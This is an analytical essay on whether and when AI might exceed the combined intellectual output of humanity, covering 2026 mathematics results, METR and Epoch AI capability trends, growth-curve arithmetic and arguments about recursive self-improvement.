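By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the updated page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That is a quarter of a list chosen for its difficulty, solved in about two months. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs.

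The Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a far more famous problem, and generations of leading mathematicians had failed to prove it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later, as reported in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

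Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. But he also said that he had steered the research towards a promising approach, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The success therefore belongs to a person and an AI together, and nobody has shown what either would have achieved alone. Mathematicians had not all been trying to prove the hypothesis either, and many experts had spent little time on it directly because they saw no clear way to start. In *FrontierMath*, a pilot collection of open problems, Epoch AI had already asked how hard people had tried to solve the problems that AI was solving.

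### One missed problem and everyone's output

Humanity scores zero on a test made up of unsolved problems, because any problem people had solved would not be on it. An AI that solves even one therefore scores higher than humanity. Such a test doesn't measure how much of what people have already done the AI could also do.

To exceed humanity at solving problems, an AI would have to be able to solve nearly all the problems that people have solved, as well as some that they haven't. One new solution meets only the second condition, which every good doctoral thesis in mathematics also meets in a small way. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s after mathematicians had failed for more than 350 years, and nobody concluded that he could do more mathematics than the rest of the profession combined.

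OpenAI's October release of 700 proofs is also far from a majority of mathematical work by volume. Epoch gave its models an offline library of 476,000 papers in pure mathematics, dated up to 2022. If each proof counted as a paper, the release would equal about 0.15 per cent of that library. The library comes from an archive that opened in 1991, so it averages about 15,000 papers a year, and the release would be nearly 5 per cent of an average year's output. That is a lot for one release, but the count doesn't measure the proofs' importance.

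Counting only the 68 Erdős problems, AI may well have produced more that autumn than all the world's mathematicians did. But most mathematicians, and nearly everyone else, were working on other things.

### Open-ended research

In the Erdős test, somebody had already stated each problem precisely, and a computer could reject every wrong answer. An AI can fail a hundred times on such problems, and the failures cost only money. Much research has neither a precisely stated problem nor an automatic way to reject wrong answers, and the evidence on how well AI does that research is less favorable.

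In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect a change in the kind of data given to a model that works with tables. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of model credits, further credits for computing, and full access to the web. The papers' authors, teams of seven and four people who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

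They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, including literature reviews, repairs to faulty computing environments and hundreds of experiments. Most researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Both authors who reviewed the papers found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own.

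The agents had trouble deciding what to do next. The agent on the personas question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model and, when these failed, concluded that no such signal would work. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents spent less than half of their model credits. They also had AI reviewers, and the agents' self-reviews never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to rethink the research.

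Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the work, but bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, since the AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in much the same ways in a repeat of one experiment. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the Erdős problems either, and the stronger GPT-6 Astra appeared only after these experiments, so the findings may already understate what AI can do. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers. They say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than steady improvement on a well-specified measure.

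## Does exponential progress lead to such a point?

The best AI systems of late 2026 outdo teams of people at some tasks, but nobody has shown one that could do everything people do in a year. Many forecasters expect steady exponential progress to close that gap. The mathematics only partly supports this expectation, because an exponential eventually passes any fixed level, without becoming infinite, but humanity's combined ability is not fixed.

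### Thirty-three doublings

Suppose an AI starts with the output of one typical person, or one human-equivalent, and doubles its output every d years. After t years its output is 2^(t/d) human-equivalents. Under the plain sum, it must reach 8.3 billion to match humanity, which takes log₂(8.3 billion), or about 33, doublings. That would take 11 years if each doubling lasts four months, 33 years if each lasts one year, and 66 years if each lasts two.

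That is a long run of doublings, but computer chips have had a comparable one. The AI researcher Toby Walsh notes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that the number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since 1975. That came to about twenty doublings by 2016, a millionfold increase.

Under the square-root rule, humanity amounts to 91,000 human-equivalents, so about 16.5 doublings are enough. This halves all the times above, but only if the ability of each copy doubles. If the number of copies doubles instead, the same rule applies to them, so each doubling raises their joint output by a factor of only 1.4 and they still need 33 doublings.

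These dates are less sensitive to the assumed starting point than to the assumed doubling time. An AI that starts out equal to a thousand people needs ten fewer doublings than one that starts out equal to one person, which saves a little over three years at the fastest pace above and twenty at the slowest. Fifty million copies, each equal to one person, would need only 7.4 more doublings under the plain sum, or about two and a half years at four months each. An error in the doubling time changes the whole forecast proportionally, so a forecaster who assumes four months when the truth is two years will predict a wait one-sixth as long as the real one.

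### When humanity grows too

People's combined output also rises, because their numbers grow and their tools improve. Let A and H be the starting abilities of the AI and of humanity, and d and h their doubling times. The two are level when

A · 2^(t/d) = H · 2^(t/h)

Taking logarithms and solving for t gives the crossing time:

t = log₂(H/A) ÷ (1/d − 1/h)

The expression in brackets is the AI's doublings per year minus humanity's, so the formula divides the gap between them by the rate at which the AI closes it.

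The table gives the crossing time in years for an AI that starts at one human-equivalent, under the plain sum. The fifteen-year doubling time is the economist Robin Hanson's figure for the world economy since the Industrial Revolution, which Marcus Hutter quotes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). The three-year column is an invented case in which people's tools improve very fast.

| AI's doubling time | Humanity stands still | Humanity doubles every 15 years | Humanity doubles every 3 years |
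|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| 1 year | 33 | 35 | 49 |
| 2 years | 66 | 76 | 198 |

Ordinary economic growth barely delays the point at which a fast-growing AI overtakes humanity. But the delay grows quickly as humanity's doubling time, h, approaches the AI's doubling time, d. The AI never overtakes humanity if h equals d, because it stays at the same fraction of humanity's ability, or if h is shorter than d, because it falls further behind.

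An AI also never overtakes humanity if humanity's total includes an equally capable rival AI. It may reach 99.9 per cent of that total, but never all of it. A forecast of a crossing therefore depends on either excluding such rivals or assuming that one system pulls well ahead of them.

### Infinity in eight years

If growth is hyperbolic, with the first doubling taking four years and each later one half as long as the one before, n doublings take 8 × (1 − 2^(−n)) years. All 33 doublings would fit into eight years, as would any larger number. Exponential growth with a constant four-year doubling time would need 132 years for the same 33. Walsh points out that many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

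The hyperbola is no longer believable by the end of the eighth year. After ten doublings, the AI is at about a thousand human-equivalents, and only three days remain before the formula reaches infinity. During the 33rd doubling, which lasts 0.03 seconds, the AI would have to add as much ability as half of humanity has, and no factory could build the computers for that in time.

The doubling time must stop shrinking at some point, and the date of the crossing depends heavily on how short it gets. If it stopped shrinking at three months, the 33 doublings would take 14¾ years. A few years of hyperbolic growth could therefore bring the crossing much closer without anything becoming infinite. Hutter similarly thinks that the laws of nature probably rule out infinite progress, but that today's computers are far enough from the physical limits to allow an enormous change before growth stops.

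### Why an exponential has no knee

An exponential curve has no "knee", a point where slow growth suddenly turns steep, though popular accounts often describe one. Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, criticises Kurzweil for seeing one. Shifting an exponential left by one doubling time doubles its height everywhere, so all stretches of equal length have the same shape once the vertical axis is rescaled. On a logarithmic vertical axis, the curve is a straight line.

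The apparent knee comes from the scale of the chart. On a chart 20 centimetres high showing all 33 doublings, the curve stays within a millimetre of the bottom for the first 25, then seems to shoot upwards. If a chart of the same height ended ten doublings earlier, the knee would appear ten doublings earlier too.

The AI's growth would therefore not change as it passed the combined ability of humanity. But people might well experience a sudden change, because they would be comparing the AI with themselves. If an AI started at one human-equivalent and doubled every four months, it would spend almost nine years below 1 per cent of humanity's ability, then reach 100 per cent in a little over two more years.

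### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the best-known attempt to explain why anything should keep doubling, which the arithmetic alone does not explain. He accepts that every technology follows an S-curve and levels off. But he argues that as one approaches its limit, the pressure to find a replacement grows, and a new technology with a higher ceiling takes over. In computing, he counts five such technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Transistors, for example, replaced vacuum tubes when engineers had run out of ways to shrink the tubes.

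Kurzweil also thinks the growth rate itself rises, because each generation of tools helps build the next. By his count, the computing speed that a given sum of money could buy doubled every three years in the early twentieth century and every year by about 2000. If an AI's doubling time began at two years and its growth rate doubled every twenty years, the 33 doublings would take 34 years instead of 66.

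The law describes a pattern of new technologies replacing old ones, but past replacements don't guarantee future ones. Suppose each technology has room for ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement. Thirty-three doublings then require four technologies, with three handovers from one to the next. If each handover had a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time, all three would do so with a probability of 73 per cent. A late handover would only delay the crossing, but one that never happened might prevent it. Hutter largely accepts the argument for a singularity but calls Kurzweil "a master of producing exponential, double exponential, and singular plots" and urges caution about how Kurzweil selects his data.

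### Ceilings

Modis objects that Kurzweil mistakes the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. Even if new technologies replace those that level off, the whole chain of technologies may level off too. In 2021 Modis wrote that the previous twenty years had brought no milestone comparable to the transistor or nuclear energy, although the exponential trend implied five. That judgment may have been premature, because people often recognise a milestone only decades later, and language models brought AI to the general public soon after he wrote.

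An S-curve also keeps AI from reaching humanity's combined level only if the curve's ceiling lies below that level. If the ceiling were twice that level, AI would reach the threshold just one doubling time later than it would on an exponential. Even a ceiling only 10 per cent above humanity's level would delay it by about three and a half doubling times. So anyone raising this objection needs evidence that the ceiling is low, and they can't get it from the shape of the curve so far.

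Intelligence might have such a ceiling. Hutter's measure of it, Υ, has a fixed maximum. He gives the example of noughts and crosses, where a player who never loses has nothing left to improve, however fast its computer becomes. Hutter doubts that people are near the top of the scale but says he cannot rule it out. Walsh sees little reason to think that the limit must be far above human intelligence, and no reason to think that people have reached it. A low ceiling on each copy's intelligence would not by itself prevent the crossing, because an owner could still run more copies. It would matter most under the best-member rule, where extra copies add nothing.

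Walsh adds an argument from computational complexity. Some problems grow so fast that exponential improvement makes little difference. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examined every line of play would need roughly 35 times the computing power to look one move further ahead. With 8.3 billion times the computing power, it could look about six moves further. But good chess programs ignore most lines, and Walsh himself says that much of AI consists of finding shortcuts around problems that are intractable in the worst case. People face the same hard problems, so an AI could exceed humanity without solving them, as long as it did better on them than people do.

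Walsh mainly disputes runaway growth. In 2016 he expected AI to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but without the exponential take-off that he calls the singularity. His paper is therefore compatible with AI becoming more intelligent than any individual human, and with AI slowly approaching the point where it exceeds all of humanity combined.

### Harder problems

Progress could also slow well below any ceiling, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Walsh gives the example of a system that improves itself forever, with each gain half the size of the one before. If the first gain is half the system's original ability, its total ability approaches twice the original and never exceeds it. Gains that shrink more slowly can add up to any level, but getting there may take a very large number of generations. If the gains are ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on of the original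 ability, the system needs more than 270 million generations to become twenty times as able.

Whether gains in AI shrink like this is an empirical question. Walsh wrote that most AI systems up to then had typically shown diminishing returns. Gains since then don't appear to have shrunk in this way, at least for tasks with checkable answers, but researchers have also spent vastly more on computing power to achieve them.

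In 2011, Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued that a "complexity brake" would slow progress. In their argument, which Walsh quotes, the deeper scientists go into a natural system such as the mind, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Kurzweil replied that the genome, which contains the design of the brain, is only about 50 million bytes long when compressed, so the design can't be endlessly complicated. His reply is not fully convincing, because a genome builds a brain only with the help of a body and years of experience. A better reply is that engineers have made AI much more capable since 2011 without first understanding how the mind works, mostly by training larger networks on more data. The brake may still apply to the sciences in which people hope to use AI, such as biology.

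In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years, so research effort would have to double that often to keep growth constant.

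Their finding doesn't refute exponential progress, because the number of transistors on a chip did keep doubling. But it shows that the doubling required an exponentially growing amount of research, and no country can double its number of researchers forever. Optimists reply that AI will do the research, so growth in AI would itself provide the additional research effort.

AI has also relied on rapidly growing inputs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If AI's progress depends on that growth, the growth would have to continue for eleven years to allow 33 doublings at four months each. By then, the capacity added each quarter would be almost 24,000 times what it is today. Even if the price of computing halved every two years, spending would have to rise more than 500-fold.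 The fastest of the three crossing times is therefore hard to believe unless progress comes to depend much less on new hardware.

### Who would notice

Hutter raises the difficulty that an intelligence explosion might happen unobserved. He imagines a virtual world full of intelligent software, running on computers that keep getting faster. If the extra speed goes equally to the inhabitants and their surroundings, their thoughts and their clocks speed up together, and they notice nothing. If they can see the outside world, it appears to slow down. People outside see the virtual society accelerate until they can't follow it, and after that it may look like noise, so they don't see intelligence grow to infinity either.

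In the crossing formula, the inhabitants have the same doubling time as the machines around them (h = d), so they never fall behind. People who merged with their computers, as Kurzweil hopes, might be in much the same position. For them, the machines would never overtake humanity.

The crossing can be real even if no one feels it, because it compares the machines with people who did not speed up. Those people could notice its effects, such as a change in who makes discoveries. Hutter also calls his uniform speed-up a caricature. In practice, software may think faster while cell cultures, factories and elections keep their old pace, and the faster mind would notice that it had to wait for them.

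### What METR and Epoch AI have measured

The best-known trend in AI ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the length of the task. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person.

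In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228 and recalculated how fast the horizon was doubling:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in the top row agree largely because METR did not retest the oldest models. Further down, changing only the tasks made progress look about 20 per cent faster.

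The doubling time gets shorter the later the period begins. This is consistent with the start of a hyperbola, but also with a one-off switch from a slower exponential to a faster one. METR compared different curves using data on models released up to March 2025, and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It also rejects the logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, tiny differences in the data lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling. However, much of the faster growth came after March 2025, so the comparison with the hyperbola is worth repeating with newer data.

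The newest measurements are the least reliable. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, and that its results were becoming more sensitive to how it analysed the data as models completed most of the tasks. By May it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

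In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that the models do worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

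Another study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), bears on whether the doubling time is still shrinking. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Even if the estimate is right, it amounts to a single halving of the doubling time, and a hyperbola requires an endless series of them.

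Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is broader because it combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above the trend that held before GPT-6 Astra. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have trained their models intensively in both fields, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work.

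Results from inside AI companies suggest that this matters a great deal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough logistic fit to those figures puts the 50 per cent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The doubling time of about five months is well within METR's range. However, the horizon is far shorter than the 16 hours at which METR's tasks stop giving reliable results.

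Reliability may be improving much more slowly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The same rough fit also shows slow growth, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. At that rate, the horizon would double in about a year and a half. These horizons are well below those OpenAI reported, so the fit is only suggestive here. On METR's own tasks, however, the trends at 50 and 80 per cent are very similar.

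### Why task length does not measure combined ability

METR's doubling times can be put directly into the crossing formula, but the results are not forecasts of the crossing. If 8.3 billion people each worked 2,000 hours a year, a 16-hour horizon would need about 40 doublings to reach their combined annual total. That would take just under ten years at 89 days per doubling, or about 21 years at 196 days.

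METR's horizon measures the length of a single task that can't be split into independent parts. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Most of humanity's work in a year likewise consists of separate jobs, done by billions of people at the same time. An unsplittable task as long as humanity's working year would take one person 8.3 billion years, so METR could not time anyone doing it.

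A longer horizon also doesn't mean proportionally more output. An agent whose horizon doubles from two hours to four can do some jobs it used to fail at, but those jobs might be worth a lot or a little. A company could also double its agents' total output by buying more computers, without changing their horizon. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so no single horizon could represent all human work.

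An index score of 174 doesn't represent twice the ability of a score of 87, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability doesn't even have a unit like the degree, which represents the same difference anywhere on the scale. Benchmarks can show which of two models is better, but a small increase in score may reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse. Without an agreed unit, he says, nobody can establish that AI ability itself is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall".

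Walsh similarly notes that anything that grows exponentially on one scale grows in a straight line on a logarithmic one. Hutter gives the example of a chess program whose score, I, rises steadily from 0 towards a perfect 1. As I approaches 1, the quantity 1/(1 − I) grows to infinity, although the program's play improves no faster than before. Its progress can therefore look steady or like a singularity, depending on the scale.

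Output has a more natural unit, since a system that does the work of two people has done twice the work of one. Forecasting when AI's output will exceed that of all humanity requires knowing how many people's work AI now does, across all kinds of work, and how quickly that number doubles. Neither METR's horizon nor Epoch AI's index measures either quantity.

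## Would self-improving machines bring it sooner?

The simplest crossing times above assume that an AI's doubling time stays fixed. An AI that helped design its successors could shorten the doubling time, and each successor could shorten it again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Whether one happens depends largely on how much AI research speeds up as the AI helping with it improves. Several groups tried to measure this in 2026.

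### Good's argument step by step

Spelled out, Good's reasoning runs as follows:

1. People build a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design a better machine than people can. If it was the best that people could build, it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The same is true of the new machine, and of every later one.
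5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and people would fall far behind.

Step 3 has the weakness already mentioned, that teams rather than individuals design machines. The gap between steps 4 and 5 is bigger. If each gain is half the previous one, as in Walsh's example, every machine still improves on its designer and so satisfies step 4, but none ever passes a fixed limit. Each generation might also take much longer to build than the last.

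Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues make a similar objection to Good's "unquestionably" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They argue that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if research runs short of something that better AI can't supply. In a survey reported by Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), all but two of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an explosion, which is a much weaker claim than Good's that one would unquestionably follow.

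### Chalmers and proportional gains

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He distinguished three levels: AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average person; AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person; and AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that, "absent defeaters", there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Defeaters include disasters, decisions not to build the next system, and active prevention by others.

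AI+ is a machine more intelligent than any individual human. AI++ is also defined against one person, but it must exceed the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. This suggests that even all of humanity combined could not match AI++, since eight billion mice together could not do intellectual work that one person can, such as writing a paper.

Chalmers assumed that people would build AI by a method they could extend, such as programming or machine learning, and that this would take them from AI to AI+. For the step from AI+ to AI++, he relied on what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes a later wording, in which an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of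 δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

The outcome depends on whether δ is an amount or a percentage. If people score 100 and each machine scores 10 points more than its designer, the tenth machine scores 200 and the hundredth 1,100. If the gain is 10 per cent instead, those machines score 259 and about 1.4 million. Nobody has a scale of intelligence for telling these cases apart.

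Even the percentage version gives only exponential growth if each generation takes the same time to build. The online post *Why AI may not foom* classes the proportionality thesis under its "straight exponential model". A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, points out that a savings account paying 1 per cent also grows exponentially, but nobody calls that a wealth explosion. At 1 per cent a year, the 33 doublings from one person to all of humanity would take about 2,300 years.

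### What the exponent decides

Sandberg's growth equation, applied to a machine's intelligence, covers the main possibilities:

dI/dt = k · I^r

Here, I is that intelligence and k is a constant that sets the starting pace. The exponent r gives the return on intelligence: when I doubles, the machine gains intelligence 2^r times as fast. Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. If r is ½, each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last. If r is 1, they all take the same time, and if r is 2, each takes half as long.

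The table shows how long a machine takes to reach various levels if it starts at 1, the level of one person, and initially improves at 10 per cent a year (k = 0.1). Humanity's combined level is 8.3 billion, using the plain sum.

| Level | r = ½ | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3 years | 6.9 years | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 612 years | 69 years | 9.99 years |
| 8.3 billion | 1.8 million years | 228 years | just under 10 years |
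| Infinity | never | never | 10 years |

The crossing comes earlier as r rises, with no sudden jump at 1. At 0.9 the machine matches humanity after about 880 years, at 1 after 228, and at 1.1 after 90. Although an r of 1.1 is mathematically an explosion, the crossing would come later than under steady exponential growth of 30 per cent a year.

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, uses the equation with r = 2. He defines a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and a strong singularity as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. In his model, AI grows in proportion to both its current level and the intelligence of its engineers. While the engineers are human, this growth is exponential. Once AI matches its engineers, it replaces them, so its growth becomes proportional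 to the square of its own level, I².

Kendiukhov measures AI by processor speed. He assumes that this speed doubles every 18 months and that the human brain was 100 times faster than the best computer of 2019. AI then needs ten years to match the brain and another 2.2 years to reach infinite speed, which puts the strong singularity around 2030. AI reaches the level of 8.3 billion people only in the last hundredth of a second of that period, so the combined-humanity threshold and the strong singularity are practically the same event in this model.

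He calls his date a lower bound, probably a very loose one. He models the engineer as a single brain. If AI had to match a profession of a million engineers before replacing them, the exponential phase would last 40 years instead of ten. He also assumes r = 2 without measuring it, and shows that the result depends on this value. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence, AI's intelligence never becomes infinite.

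Random fluctuations can also delay the explosion. With one set of values, the model reaches infinity after 25 periods if growth is smooth. Simulations with noise took from 25 to 200 periods to reach it, and some still had not when they stopped at 200.

### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

Yudkowsky asks how much an AI would gain by using its intelligence to improve its own thinking, which he treats as an open question in economics. He illustrates the possibilities with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The reactor's behaviour depended on its multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to.

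While the factor was below 1, every chain of fissions died out. Each time the team pulled a control rod out a little further, the neutron level rose and then settled. With a factor of ½, each neutron from outside leads to 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, or 2 neutrons in total. At 0.9 the total is 10. When the factor reached 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

The doubling took two minutes only because a few neutrons are released late. If all of them had been released immediately, it would have taken a tenth of a second with the same multiplication factor. The speed of an intelligence explosion would likewise depend on both the size of each round of improvement and how long it takes.

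Yudkowsky sketches three outcomes for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns on thinking are roughly logarithmic. An AI that puts a million units of effort into improving itself might gain 14 units of ability, and reinvesting those 14 units would add only about 0.00001 to the gain. Millions of copies of von Neumann would then achieve little more than one. In "intelligence combustion", each round of improvement yields slightly more than the last (a factor just above 1), as it has in the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth for everyone. In an "intelligence explosion", the factor is well above 1 and the rounds are short, because an AI can rewrite its software or obtain more computers without waiting for anyone to build a factory.

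Yudkowsky's main argument for the explosion comes from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the previous step of similar size, so better brains apparently did not require exponentially more effort. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves larger or faster brains, as an AI could. These are reasons to take the explosion seriously, but they don't give a value for r. Natural selection works very differently from engineering, and Yudkowsky calls this short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

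### How strong the loop was in 2026

According to the R&D Automation Index that Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Naam notes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the index recorded no research task that AI had completed entirely on its own. Anthropic also said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

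Those findings are consistent, since the parts of research that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go. If Claude had done its 26 per cent instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, a project would have finished only 1.35 times as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues, who are economists, tried to estimate r directly. They asked by what percentage the rate of discovery rises when AI algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. Better algorithms affect that rate directly, because each discovery can make the next one easier or harder. They also make AI more capable, which helps it find the next improvement. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1, so a self-sustaining acceleration in AI requires AI to contribute strongly to its own improvement.

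The calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year, so the economists assume that a given percentage increase in research effort yields the same percentage increase in efficiency. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those points must raise research effort enough to produce the next 2.7-fold improvement just as quickly, which requires an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

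The actual figure was about 9 per cent at most. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, and the company's engineers said in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, but they also think the return per point has been rising.

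Naam thinks the shortfall is much larger, estimating that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the economists' formula, that would mean AI had raised research effort by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 points. So the disagreement could be over how much AI has already sped up researchers, and their own impressions of the speedup are poor evidence.

Naam also argues that full automation requires AI to complete many research tasks in sequence reliably, while OpenAI's models succeeded without help on only 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes. If each step independently had an 86 per cent chance of success, an eight-hour job of 32 steps would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. OpenAI's agents do far better than that on tasks of four to eight hours, so they evidently recover from many of their mistakes.

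In November, METR estimated from Anthropic's benchmark scores that the company's pace had roughly doubled. The scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae reports that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, with people still using it mainly as an assistant. A few days earlier, Anthropic had warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, in a filing quoted by Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*.

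The arithmetic of Fermi's reactor shows why a twofold speed-up need not mean an explosion. If each unit of progress by people and computers leads to another half unit through AI, the pace doubles and then settles. The 9 per cent figure implies a loop with nearly 0.6 of the strength needed to sustain itself, which would eventually multiply the pace by about 2.3. Naam's range implies 1.1 to 1.25. If 80 per cent of METR's speed-up came from AI, AI alone had multiplied the pace by about 1.7. That is hard to reconcile with Naam's range but fits easily with a loop that is still too weak to sustain itself.

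A loop above 1 would also pass through 1.7 on its way up, so only later measurements can show whether the pace is settling. The estimates so far don't form a clear trend. Anthropic's published figures had been at least 1.5 and then 1.7, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came from including unreleased models. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows that speed is a poor guide to whether a loop is self-amplifying. A laboratory with enough money and staff can progress quickly without such a loop, while a loop that has just become self-amplifying may at first be too slow to notice.

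AI may also have caused less of the speed-up than METR guessed. Hyperdimensional reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on computers was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's statement about training compute only partly answers this objection, because laboratories also need computers for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 was used for final training runs.

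Forecasts of where the self-improvement loop goes next depend heavily on how hard it is to find further gains in AI research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* sets out two views. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI suddenly improved, with many easy gains for anyone persistent enough to look for them. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who fitted an economic model to the industry's spending, conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. Both views could be right for a while, since persistent AI agents might use up the easy gains very quickly.

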